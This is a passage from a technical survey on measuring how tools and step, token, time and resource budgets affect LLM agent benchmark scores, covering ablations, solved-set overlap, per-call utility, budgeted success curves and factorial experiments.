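The split shows two large effects that nearly cancel. Seeing the names adds 24.9 points, but getting them through the translator instead of the lookup lowers the score by 18.3. The ordinary ablation finds only the net effect of 6.6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so on its own it suggests that the translator hardly matters.

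This interpretation depends on the two tools showing the same information, so Khoeurn and colleagues counted the columns whose names the agent had seen before its final query. The average was 13.6 with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup, including 92% and 95%, respectively, of the columns that the reference query needs. In 35 of 411 pairs of runs, the agent saw fewer of the needed columns with the translator, often after a failed call. In the other pairs, the agent still scored 13.3 points lower with the translator.

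The translator hurts mainly because the agent spends steps on it and then writes the query by hand anyway. In each run of the 197 tasks, Gemini built its final query on the translator's output only about ten times. The translator can't combine tables that are more than one link apart, and about one in seven of the predefined business measures fails to translate on BigQuery. A better translator could score higher, so the 18.3-point drop applies to this tool, not to translators in general. The setups being compared also differed in prompt wording and number of steps. To check the effect of wording, the researchers removed the detailed instructions and worked examples from both prompts. On a different set of tasks, this increased the translator's disadvantage from 8.4 to 12.3 points.

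How much it helps to see the names depends on how easily the agent can guess them. In the 135 tasks that use SQLite, another database system, the business terms often resemble the column names. For example, the term `Album__albumId` refers to the column `AlbumId`. The researchers made copies of these databases in which every table and column has a meaningless name, such as `c_06e4c`, but kept the data and the business terms the same.

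| Tasks | Model | Translator | Lookup | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, original names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| SQLite, meaningless names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% |
| SQLite, original names | Qwen3.5-27B | 59.5% | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| SQLite, meaningless names | Qwen3.5-27B | 47.4% | 60.7% | 14.8% |
| BigQuery, original names | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% |

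For Gemini, renaming increases the effect of the ordinary ablation from 3.2 to 56.8 points. The translator is unchanged and still 8.4 points worse than the lookup, but a developer who looked only at the ablation would conclude that it had become essential. On BigQuery, Qwen3.5-27B depends heavily on the translator even with the original names, because it rarely guesses them.

The lookup scored higher than the translator in all eight combinations of model and database tested, and significantly higher in six. For Qwen3.5-27B, the translator had scored higher until the parser was repaired, because the parser had been rejecting long queries. The results show that an ablation can't distinguish whether a tool helps through what it reveals or through what it does. They come from one agent and one family of benchmarks, so they don't show that tools are generally more useful for what they reveal.

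A substitute that returns too much information would cause a different error. The researchers also tested a lookup that returns every column in a group of data, not just the ones the agent asks about. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 26.9% with this fuller lookup and 20.7% with the matched one, while Gemini did slightly better with the matched one. Comparing the translator only with the fuller lookup would have mixed the translator's effect with that of the extra columns.

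### Which problems need the tool

Solved-set analysis compares the list of problems an agent solves with tools to the list it solves without them. Average scores don't show which problems the tools help with. If an agent solves 60 of 100 problems in both conditions, they may be the same 60, or the agent may solve 20 problems only with tools and 20 others only without them.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested two agents that answer questions about images, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, with and without tools. Both agents can write and run code, for instance to enlarge part of a picture. On 15 benchmarks, the researchers compared each agent with the same agent given a prompt that forbids it to write code, and with a separate model trained on examples from DeepEyesV2's training data that they had rewritten to remove the tool calls.

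Let T be the set of problems that an agent solves with tools, F the set it solves when the prompt forbids them, and R the set that the separate model solves. The overlap is

|T ∩ (F ∪ R)| / |T|

It was 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme. In one example, the agent is asked what a glove in a photograph of street food is made of. It writes code that only displays the original photograph again, and then answers correctly. A model without tools also answers correctly.

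Success with either F or R counts toward these percentages, so the alternatives get two chances at each problem. If only F counts, the detailed results imply an overlap of about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme. On TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, DeepEyesV2's overlap falls from 82% to 54%. DeepEyesV2 scored 41.5% on that benchmark with tools and 33.1% without, so its tools may well have helped.

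Thyme's figure has a bigger problem, because Thyme called a tool on only about 800 of some 28,000 problems. The 96% therefore mostly compares two sets of answers that were both given without a tool call. On LogicVista, a reasoning benchmark, Thyme never called a tool, yet the analysis counts 14.4% of the problems Thyme solved as solved only with tools. Those differences must come from the changed prompt or from chance. DeepEyesV2 did call tools on LogicVista, and its share is only slightly higher, at 17.7%. Running the agent with tools a second time and counting the problems it solved only the first time would show how much of such a share is due to chance.

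The overlap also leaves out the problems that an agent solves only without tools. Guo and colleagues report these separately, counting only problems on which the agent called a tool. On those problems, DeepEyesV2 answered 52.3% correctly both with tools and under the ban, and 29.0% wrongly both ways. It answered 9.3% correctly only with tools and 9.4% correctly only without them. The net effect is close to zero, but thousands of answers changed, some of them probably by chance.

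To see which part of a tool call matters, the researchers edited stored episodes. They either kept the call and blanked out its result, as if the tool had done nothing, or kept the result and deleted the call. Blanking the result changed whether DeepEyesV2 answered correctly less often than deleting the call did. On the benchmarks of real-world images, 90.0% of its outcomes stayed the same without the result, compared with 82.8% without the call. This suggests that the agent often relies little on what the code returns. Deleting the call may also disrupt the agent in itself, because it leaves a result in the text with no explanation of where it came from.

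Zhang and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the calculator problems. Qwen3-4B solved 673 problems with the working calculator but not with the no-op one. It also solved 603 of these (89.6%) by plain reasoning, so the calculator mostly restored an ability lost in the tool-calling set-up. The share was lower on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1-mini solved 32 of 57 such questions (56%) without tools. Answers there depend more on facts that the model may not have learned.

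Thyme and DeepEyesV2 are small agents, with about 7 billion parameters each, and many of their test questions concern things that are visible in the picture from the start. A high overlap on such questions is expected. It shows that the benchmarks are a poor test of tool use, at least for these agents, but larger agents might still benefit from tools on harder images.

### Scoring individual calls

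The methods so far compare whole episodes. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, instead ask whether each call brings the agent closer to solving the task. They define the marginal tool utility of call i as

Δᵢ = P(success | calls 1 to i) − P(success | calls 1 to i − 1)

If the invoice agent has a 50% chance of giving the right answer before it reads the disputes and a 95% chance afterwards, the call that reads them has a utility of 0.45. Reading the same record again has a utility of zero. Tool efficiency, η, is the share of calls with a utility above zero.

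A researcher could estimate each probability by restarting the agent many times from that point in the episode. That takes a lot of computation, so Iskandar and Gamez had GPT-5.4 read the episode before and after each call and judge only whether the utility was positive. They tested the method on 25 bug-fixing tasks from the APEX-SWE benchmark. The agent could read error logs, the developers' chat messages and the project's tickets (written reports and requests).

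| Tool | GPT-5.3-Codex: useful calls | Other calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro: useful calls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error logs | 52 | 27 | 26 | 21 |
| Developers' chat | 7 | 42 | 3 | 20 |
| Tickets | 23 | 53 | 3 | 31 |

They then removed tools to check these judgements. With all three tools, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 tasks and Gemini solved 9. With only the logs, both solved 9. With none of the three, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 6 (24%) and Gemini solved 5 (20%). These results are consistent with the judge's assessment, but the drops from removing the logs were only three and four tasks. The researchers removed the chat and the tickets together, so the test can't show what either contributes alone. They also never removed only the logs, so it can't show whether the chat and tickets would have made up for part of that loss.

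A more basic weakness is how the method adds up calls. By definition, the true utilities in an episode sum to the final chance of success minus the chance at the start. The judge gives only the sign of each call's utility, so Iskandar and Gamez subtract the number of other calls from the number of useful ones. If the invoice agent reads the disputes once and then twice more for no reason, `read_disputes` gets a total of −1 and counts as not useful, although the first call decided the answer. A tool that provides one essential fact after several failed searches has the same problem. The count measures how often calls to a tool help, so it is useful for finding waste but risky as a basis for deleting the tool.

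TAE-Bench measures something similar without asking a model to judge each call. For every task, people built a graph of the facts and intermediate results that an agent might need, with a check for each. A call gets credit if it is the first to satisfy one of these checks or if it helps make such a call possible. On one task that both models solved, GPT-6.1 Sol found new evidence in 2 of its 3 steps, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 2 of 15. But an agent can succeed without a high share of credited calls. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 harder tasks, with average shares of 52.4% and 33.9% in the episodes they solved. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a finite graph can miss useful exploration, such as a search that rules out a wrong explanation.

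Neither measure replaces an ablation, because a call can provide a useful fact that the agent would otherwise have found with a different tool. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex made 23 useful calls to the ticket tool but solved no fewer tasks without it.

### Tasks that are impossible without the tool

Models cannot solve some tasks by guessing or from prior knowledge. Khoeurn and colleagues created such tasks with an earlier version of their renamed databases, in which some written descriptions still used the old column names. With neither the translator nor the lookup, all three models scored 0%. Gemini scored 69.1% with the translator and 84.4% with the lookup. In the later version, whose scores are in the table above, the researchers updated the descriptions as well. Some of these contained sample queries with the new names, which explains why Gemini still solved 22.2% of the tasks without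 either tool. On the 24 tasks where the agent's list of business terms revealed none of the new names, no model succeeded in any of its 72 attempts.

These tasks therefore require a tool that reveals the names, but it need not be the translator, since the lookup works better. Researchers can call a particular tool indispensable only if they show that nothing else available to the agent provides the same information.

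Designers can build this kind of dependence into a task. The paired invoice tasks from earlier, identical except for an open dispute, already have it, since one answer is "hold" and the other "escalate". Without `read_disputes`, the agent sees the same text both times, so it answers "hold" with the same probability q in both cases. Its expected number of correct answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, whatever the model's ability. Any average above 50% over many such pairs must come from the tool or from a leak. This makes the test much easier to interpret than one in which models solve 90% of the problems by plain reasoning.

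Tools that change the environment can be indispensable because the grader checks the change. Iskandar and Gamez did not remove `apply_patch`, the tool their agents use to edit code, because they suspected that the agents could not complete any task without it. They may be wrong, since the agents also have a command line, and a capable model can usually edit a file with ordinary commands. Removing `apply_patch` might then show only how much easier the tool makes editing. Similarly, agents in TAE-Bench could still use Python if the calculator were removed.

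## Varying the step, token and time budget

An agent that lacks a convenient tool can often reach the same result by a longer route if its budget allows the extra steps. Every harness sets some budget, if only to stop agents that would otherwise run forever. A score therefore measures what an agent achieves within its budget, and changing the budget can change how the models rank as well as their scores.

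### What each limit counts

| Budget | What it limits | Why equal limits can be unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model calls in an episode | One reply can contain one tool request or several |
| Tool calls | Requests that the harness runs | One call can read a single record or run a long program |
| Completion cap | Tokens in one reply | Hidden reasoning can use up part of it |
| Total tokens | All tokens in an episode | Models split the same text into different numbers of tokens |
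| Time | Seconds from start to stop | Some models run on faster or less busy servers |
| Money | The cost of model calls and machines | Companies charge different prices and change them |
| Memory and processors | The machine that runs the tools | Some solutions need a larger machine than others |

As the invoice example showed, an agent that requests two records in one reply needs fewer steps than one that fetches them one at a time. A limit of three tool calls would affect both agents equally, but it would favour an agent that can write programs, since one call to a Python tool can read a hundred invoices.

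The harness also affects what fits into a step. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents arrange and animate objects in a 3D modelling program, tested Claude Sonnet 5 in the benchmark's own harness and in Claude Code, with the same step limits. The model scored 39.5 out of 100 in the benchmark's harness and 34.6 in Claude Code. The two harnesses divide reading images, editing and checking into steps differently, so equal limits did not guarantee equal numbers of actions. Their prompts and memory handling also differed, so the 4.9-point gap can't be attributed to step counting alone.

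How much text a token limit allows depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If model A's tokenizer turns a page into 1,000 tokens and model B's turns it into 1,250, a budget of 100,000 tokens covers 100 pages for A and 80 for B. Some models also reason at length before they reply, and the companies that serve them may not show this reasoning. If the reasoning counts towards a completion cap of 4,000 tokens, a model that uses 3,900 for reasoning has 100 left for its tool call, which may be cut off.

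Tokens also add up faster than steps, because in most harnesses the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds a tokens, the model reads

nP + a × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens over n steps. With P = 2,000 and a = 500, four steps take 11,000 tokens and eight take 30,000. Long tool results have an even larger effect. This is why Qwen3-30B-A3B, in the UniACE comparison of live and stored web pages, read far more tokens live in the same number of steps.

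Users usually care most about time and money, but the time and money a task takes can change while the agent stays the same. A model answers faster on an idle server than on a busy one, and a price cut lets it take more steps for the same money.

Most harnesses set several limits at once, and the first one the agent reaches ends the episode. If a researcher raises the step limit and sees no improvement, the agents may have run out of time or tokens instead. The log should therefore record which limit ended each episode.

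### Success within k calls

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, an offline benchmark with simulated tool failures, describe success as a curve over many possible limits. For N tasks, the budgeted success rate is

S(k) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[the agent solves task i with at most k tool calls]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It solves six, using 2, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 12 calls, and fails the other four. Four of the successes took five calls or fewer, so S(5) = 0.4. Raising the limit to ten adds the task that took eight calls, so S(10) = 0.5. Raising it to 15 adds the task that took 12, so S(15) = 0.6. The curve never falls, because raising k can add successes but not remove them. It stays at 0.6 from k = 12 onward because the agent failed the remaining four tasks.

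The area under the curve combines the number of successes and the number of calls they took in one figure. For the invented agent, the average of S(k) over k = 1 to 15 is 6.3/15 = 0.42. A second agent that solves only five tasks, each with two calls, averages 7/15, or about 0.47, so it has the larger area although it solves fewer tasks. If k runs to 30 instead, the order reverses, with averages of 0.51 for the first agent and 0.48 for the second. An area is therefore hard to interpret without its range of k, and publishing the whole curve is safer.

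Sigdel and Baral computed S(k) at 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls for three agents. All three curves are flat at 0.25, and Sigdel and Baral conclude that planning holds the agents back more than the limit does. But these agents are scripted programs, not language models, and they make only about three calls per task on average, so limits of four or more can rarely affect them. A flat curve is evidence against the usefulness of a larger budget only if the agent tries to use the extra calls.

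Some tasks also need more than k calls, so no agent can solve them within the limit except by guessing. If task i needs at least mᵢ calls, then

S(k) ≤ C(k) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[mᵢ ≤ k]

If three of the ten invented tasks need six calls or more, an agent can solve at most seven within five calls, so C(5) = 0.7. The agent's S(5) of 0.4 is then 57% of the maximum. Without this ceiling, readers couldn't tell whether a low score at a small limit came from an inefficient agent or from long tasks.

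### Stopping a run or cutting it afterwards

To compute S(k), the researcher lets the agent finish its run and then counts only the successes that took at most k calls. Alternatively, the harness can stop the agent after k calls. Both methods give the same expected score if the agent doesn't know about the limit and an unfinished episode counts as a failure, because the agent behaves the same way up to the limit. One set of long runs can therefore replace separate runs at every smaller limit.

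That no longer holds if the harness does anything at the limit other than stop, such as asking for a final answer. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using agents that search a memory of past conversations to answer questions. In the original 10,000 runs, a low step limit kept Qwen3-8B to at most two searches. The researchers repeated the 4,485 runs that had used exactly two searches, this time with a limit of six steps and letting the agent decide when to stop. They kept the other runs as they were.

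| Outcome for Qwen3-8B, all 10,000 runs | Low step limit | Six-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct within two searches | 61.52% | 52.80% |
| Wrong within two searches | 38.48% | 9.55% |
| More than two searches | 0% | 37.65% |
| Correct after any number of searches | 61.52% | 63.23% |

Raising the limit increases final success by only 1.7 points, but it changes how the agent fails. With the low limit, every failure is a wrong answer after one or two searches, while most failures with the higher limit are wrong answers after a longer search. A developer who saw only the first column might try to improve the agent's reading of the evidence, but the second column suggests that the agent also fails to stop searching when it should.

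The top row shows that capping runs in advance and cutting longer runs afterwards can give different scores. Both columns report success within two searches, but the runs with the low cap score 8.7 points higher than the longer runs cut at two. Apparently the cap made the agent answer sooner than it otherwise would have, and many of those early answers were right. The difference was 1.75 points for Qwen3-32B and almost zero for Qwen3-235B, so cutting longer runs afterwards would have exaggerated the gap between the small model and the large ones.

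The choice of k can also change which system scores higher, even when the runs themselves stay the same. Shao and colleagues compared two memory systems, HippoRAG and LiCoMemory, using Qwen3-8B and a history with 400 irrelevant conversations. HippoRAG makes a single pass through the memory and scored 58.15% at every limit. LiCoMemory, which can search repeatedly, scored 52.20% within two searches and 63.10% within five. A company that pays for each search would therefore choose a different system from one that cares only about accuracy.

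### Telling the agent about the limit

A limit in the prompt can change what the agent does from its first step. An invoice agent that knows it has only three steps might combine two lookups, or it might skip the disputes and guess. In the ZebraArena puzzles, stating a tight limit was enough to make Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy collapse.

Shao and colleagues did not vary the prompt with k, because a new prompt would have changed the runs as well as the rule for counting them. But a developer can usually tell an agent how many steps it has, and an agent that plans well should benefit. To measure this benefit, a researcher has to run the agent again at each limit, with the limit in the prompt. Running the agent at the same limit without telling it would then show how much of the effect comes from knowing the limit.

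### How much extra steps help

In *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents search the live web to answer a series of linked questions about scientific papers, so the test is not fully offline. The researchers tested limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. The share of series with every answer correct rose between 5 and 10 but hardly changed between 10 and 15. Far fewer episodes failed by running out of calls with a limit of 10 than with a limit of 5, which explains much of the first gain.

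Dong and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that more calls don't fix the remaining problems, such as misreading figures or failing to combine evidence. The test's rules also contribute to the plateau. The harness switches off the tools for the last question, so extra calls can't help at that point and the agent has to answer from what it has already collected. One wrong answer fails the whole series. When the researchers allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially. The paper also describes the limit as ten steps in one place and ten tool calls in another, and these can differ because its agents can write code to call their tools. Other benchmarks should therefore not copy the limit of ten.

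SceneActBench shows much larger effects. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues scored the saved work of 11 configurations at points between 10 and 150 steps. The overall score rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the lowest limit to the highest, depending on the configuration, and the ranking changed as the limit increased.

The gains also depended on the task. Finding the position from which a picture was taken improved by 51.3 points on average, with gains from 15.7 to 79.2. The gain was between 2.7 and 8.8 points for building furniture from scratch, and between −3.0 and 6.1 for animating doors and drawers. The main leaderboard allows 30 steps for the camera task, and the best score there is 34.5. A configuration that gained 79.2 points must have scored at least 79.2 in the end, so most of its ability doesn't show up under the 30-step limit.

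Unlike S(k), these curves can fall, because SceneActBench grades unfinished work, which an agent can spoil with a later edit. S(k) counts an episode only once the agent has finished successfully. If a curve falls, the agent needs a better way to recognise when to stop, or at least a way to keep its best version.

Comparing different agents is a misleading way to judge whether more steps help. Across the 11 configurations, those that used a larger share of their available steps tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% of its steps and GPT 5.4 Medium used 32.8%, but they scored nearly the same, at 48.9 and 48.7. An agent may take many steps because it is careful or because it is stuck. Measuring the effect of extra steps requires running the same agent at several step limits.

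*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 406 office tasks, such as preparing a workbook from a folder of engineering data. Its weighted score gives partial credit for each requirement the finished work meets, and a run counts towards the score only once it has ended. The researchers recorded scores at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 out of 100 within 16 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 within 18, DeepSeek-V4-Pro within 22, DeepSeek-V4-Flash within 24 and Kimi-K2.5 within 42. Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi would look far worse under a 20-turn limit than under a 48-turn limit, because many of Kimi's runs would not have finished by turn 20.

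How quickly a model reaches 40 is a poor predictor of its final result. Astra and Claude got there only two turns apart, but Astra eventually met every requirement on 74.4% of the tasks and Claude on 50.7%. The harness also had a large effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished with a weighted score of 61.9 in OfficeTown's own harness, 48.6 in Pi and 40.7 in OpenCode. Switching the model from high to low reasoning effort made almost no difference (62.1 with low effort). Wei and colleagues compared results at equal numbers of turns but did not match the number of tokens.

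A larger limit may also help only some models. With a third memory system, MemOS-Tree, Shao and colleagues found that raising the search limit k from two to six added 11.2 points for Qwen3-235B, 0.2 for Qwen3-8B and nothing for Qwen3-32B. The two smaller models also used extra searches, but these almost never led to correct answers.

### Training gains that need a large budget

Reinforcement learning has a model practise a task and strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents before and after this training at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the normal turn limit. A turn is an action and its result, equivalent to a step, and the prompt always stated how many turns remained. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a task in at least one of eight attempts.

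| Task | Full limit | Quarter: before training | Quarter: after | Full: before training | Full: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 70 turns | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 10 turns | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 24 turns | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 10 turns | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

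With the full limit, training improves results on all four tasks by 3.8 to 12.5 points. With a quarter of that limit, the gain disappears or becomes a loss, and the larger Qwen3-8B loses 11.3 points on the programming tasks. Testing only the full limit would therefore miss that a developer with a strict limit would do better with the untrained model.

To check whether the short limit had made the tasks impossible, the researchers calculated the highest possible success rate at each limit. For FrozenLake, they found the shortest path across each grid. For BFCL, they used the benchmark's reference solutions, which give only an estimate because a shorter solution may exist. On the programming and database tasks, the agent submits a complete solution every turn, so it could in principle succeed in one turn, and the highest possible rate is 100% at any limit. The trained model still lost its advantage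 on these tasks.

A likely explanation is that training mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns. The researchers put both versions of the model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations, but in 67.3% and 65.7% of those just after an error.

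The reversal doesn't happen with every training method. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B scored 38.5% at a quarter of the limit after training with PPO, an older algorithm, up from 30.3% before training. Varying the limit from task to task during training, with the same algorithm as in the table, raised the programming score from 29.2% to 38.1% at a quarter of the limit and from 59.0% to 61.2% at the full limit. A test limit close to the training limit can therefore favour a model, and the training limit is not public for most commercial models.

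### Memory, processors and time

The programs that an agent runs need memory and processor time, so these resources are also part of the budget. Anthropic measured their effect using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work at a command line. Each task specifies the resources it should get. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic's system treated this amount as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, so a program could not use more memory, even briefly.

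gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a summary of the study, lists six settings: the specified amount, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times that amount, and no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Between the strictest setting and no limit, the score rose by six percentage points (p < 0.01). Two laboratories could thus publish noticeably different scores for the same model because one of them used larger machines.

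The strictest setting had an infrastructure error rate of 5.8%, and according to gu-log, raising the limit to three times the specified amount mainly fixed these errors. Fixing them probably doesn't account for the whole gain. If all of them disappeared and, say, 60% of the rescued episodes passed, the score would rise by about 3.5 points. The rest could come from solutions that only work on a larger machine, such as loading a whole dataset into memory. In that case, the extra memory changes which solutions pass, as well as making the test more reliable.

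Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, memory and processors for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but the new limits may not explain the whole improvement, because the maintainers also repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and replies that exceed the token limit. The new limits also depend on the agents used to set them, so a future agent that writes more demanding programs could run into limits that no current agent reaches.

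### Scoring an episode that the limit cut off

An agent may already have solved the task when it reaches the limit. A coding agent, for example, might have repaired a bug and still be running extra tests when its time runs out. This episode fails if the agent is required to finish, but passes if only the files are graded.

The difference between the rules can be large. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and finishes 60, of which it solves 45. The limit stops the other 40, but in 10 of those the agent had already put the environment in the correct state.

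| Treatment of the 40 unfinished episodes | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Grade the state they left behind | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Leave them out | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Leaving unfinished episodes out of the score is the worst choice, because agents usually run out of time on harder tasks. An agent could then raise its score by working slowly on difficult tasks. However, researchers can repeat episodes that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut in the data centre, provided they apply the same rule to every model. Memory errors are harder to classify, since the cause may be a memory limit that is too strict or an inefficient program that the agent wrote.

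Grading the final state suits tasks where only the result matters, such as repairing code, but an agent can pass because the limit stopped it when the state happened to be correct. An invoice agent might set the status to "on hold" before reading anything and correct it later if needed. If the limit stops the agent before it reads further and the invoice is disputed, the run passes. A milestone that requires reading the disputes first would catch this.

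Some harnesses allow an agent that reaches the limit one extra reply. In EpiBench, the agent can use it to sum up its search and give an answer. This separates agents that had found the evidence from those that had not, but it adds a model call beyond the stated limit. It also encourages guessing, which is a serious problem when the only possible answers are "escalate" and "hold".

Counting unfinished episodes as failures is reasonable when someone, such as a customer, is waiting for the agent to finish. Zhu, Jin and colleagues apply the same rule in training, where a run that uses up its turns without success earns no reward. Whichever rule researchers choose, it helps to publish how many episodes each limit stopped and how many of those had already reached a correct state, so that readers can work out the score under any of the three rules in the table.

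## How tool access and budgets interact

An invoice agent that has to choose among 60 tools instead of three may reason for longer before its first call. If the completion cap is low, the reply can end before the call appears, and the episode fails. With a higher cap, the same agent may handle 60 tools easily. How much the extra tools hurt performance then depends on the cap, and a researcher has to vary both to detect this.

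### What changing one thing at a time misses

Suppose a researcher runs the invoice agent in four conditions, with these invented results:

| | 3 tools | 60 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 tokens | 80% | 50% |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 82% | 80% |

Someone who starts with three tools and the low cap, then varies each factor separately, tests only three of the four combinations. The larger menu lowers the result by 30 points and the higher cap raises it by 2, so if the effects simply added, both changes together would give 52%, but the actual result is 80%. The credit each change gets also depends on the order, since raising the cap adds 2 points before the menu grows and 30 points afterwards.

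A factorial experiment runs every combination of the chosen levels. The researcher can then calculate the interaction, which for two factors is a difference of differences:

I = [s(60 tools, high cap) − s(3 tools, high cap)] − [s(60 tools, low cap) − s(3 tools, low cap)]

I = (80 − 82) − (50 − 80) = +28 points

Swapping the roles of menu and cap does not change the interaction. If the interaction is zero, changing the menu has the same effect under both caps, and changing the cap has the same effect with both menus.

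Anand and colleagues tested a program with a two-register memory. Adding registers and hiding their values each did little harm alone, but the interaction between the two changes was −98 points, so testing them separately would have missed the program's weakness.

Factorial experiments also use runs efficiently because every run counts towards every comparison, as the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* explains. With 100 episodes in each of the four conditions, the average effects of the menu and the cap each come from comparing 200 episodes with the other 200. Changing one thing at a time would take 600 episodes, rather than 400, to match that precision.

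The number of combinations grows quickly, though. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) crosses seven evaluation settings, seven models, three menu sizes, six ways of filtering the menu and 30 tasks, which takes 26,460 runs. Measuring an interaction also takes four times as many runs as measuring an average effect with the same precision, because its standard error is twice as large when conditions are equally noisy. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a factorial experiment on coding agents, used 544 runs per condition and was designed to detect a 10-point effect of telling agents their budget.

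Sometimes the extra conditions show that tool access and step limit barely interact. In *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, and can also call tools made for particular applications. The researchers tested seven agents with and without the tools, at limits of 15 and 50 steps, and averaged three runs of each condition. Tools raised the score of OpenAI's o3 by 12.1 points at 15 steps and 12.4 at 50, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet by 5.1 and 3.2. Across all seven agents, the gain at 50 steps minus the gain at 15 steps was between −3.5 and +0.8 points. The paper's summary illustrates the benefit with o3 at 15 steps (8.3% to 20.4%) and Claude at 50 (40.1% to 43.3%), which could suggest that tools help less when agents have more steps, but the contrast is mostly between the two models.

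### ToolBottleneckBench: one task under different pressures

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, studied these interactions in a sandbox of invented accounting, email, file and calendar records. They wrote 36 task families. A family fixes the request, the facts that decide it, the correct answer, the records the agent must cite, the permitted changes and the tools that do the work. One family, much like the invoice task, asks whether to escalate an overdue case. A program then generates matched variants of each family that differ in one of four "pressures":

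| Pressure | Levels |
|---|---|
| Catalogue: tools that exist in the system | 32, 512 or 2,048, from which a search program picks 16 to show the model |
| Menu: tool descriptions shown to the model | 8, 32 or 128 |
| Workflow: records the agent must read | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Encoding of the returned records | Plain JSON or one of three more structured formats |

The main experiment crosses the lowest and highest levels of menu and workflow with two of the encodings. The extra tools in a larger menu resemble the necessary ones but serve a different workspace, region or collection. Each request identifies the correct one, so the right tools are never ambiguous.

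The budgets stay the same for all 21 configurations. Each reply can have at most 1,024 tokens and each episode at most 128,000. The agent can make up to two more calls than the task requires, and the harness ends the episode early once the agent can no longer succeed within that limit.

To pass, an episode must meet nine obligations, which the grader checks in order: the required tools were available; the agent used them; it made the necessary calls in a valid order, gave the exact answer, and cited the right records; it made the requested change, if any, and changed nothing else; and it stayed within the token budget and call limit and ended with a complete reply. For each failure, the software records the first unmet obligation and a flag for how the episode ended, including which limit stopped it, if any.

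Increasing the number of available tools from 8 to 128 lowered the success rate by 12.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from 9.9 to 14.6. In these runs, the menu shrank to the necessary tools after the agent's first successful choice. This isn't possible in a real harness because it requires knowing in advance which tools the task needs. When the full menu stayed visible throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

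The longer workflow made almost no difference on average (+0.8 points), but its effect ranged from −30.6 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to +34.7 for HY4 Preview. The call limit may explain some of the gains, because it rises with the number of required calls. An agent that habitually reads six records would exceed the limit of four calls on a task that needs two, but pass one that needs six. The encodings had small effects, and the interaction between menu and workflow (+3.0 points) was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

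### Why a longer menu runs into the completion cap

Few configurations lost close to the average of 12.3 points. Eight never had a reply cut off with the large menu, and their scores changed by less than 3 points. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were cut off in more than half of their large-menu episodes and lost over 50 points each.

The completion cap limits only what the model writes, so tool descriptions don't count towards it. But a longer tool menu can lead a model to write more reasoning before it acts. In the nine configurations for which providers reported reasoning tokens, the cap cut off 171 first replies to the large menu, and 120 of these contained only reasoning. Most came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

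Models that reason for too long might also choose badly, so this pattern doesn't prove that the cap caused the losses. Xu and colleagues therefore raised the cap to 16,384 tokens, sixteen times the original, for six configurations that were often cut off and two that rarely or never were. They ran both caps at the same time and repeated every condition twice.

| Configuration | Large-menu episodes cut off, low cap | Effect of larger menu, low cap | Effect of larger menu, high cap |
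|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9% | −62.8 | −2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.8% | −61.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 51.4% | −46.5 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37.5% | −35.1 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.9% | −29.5 | +0.7 |
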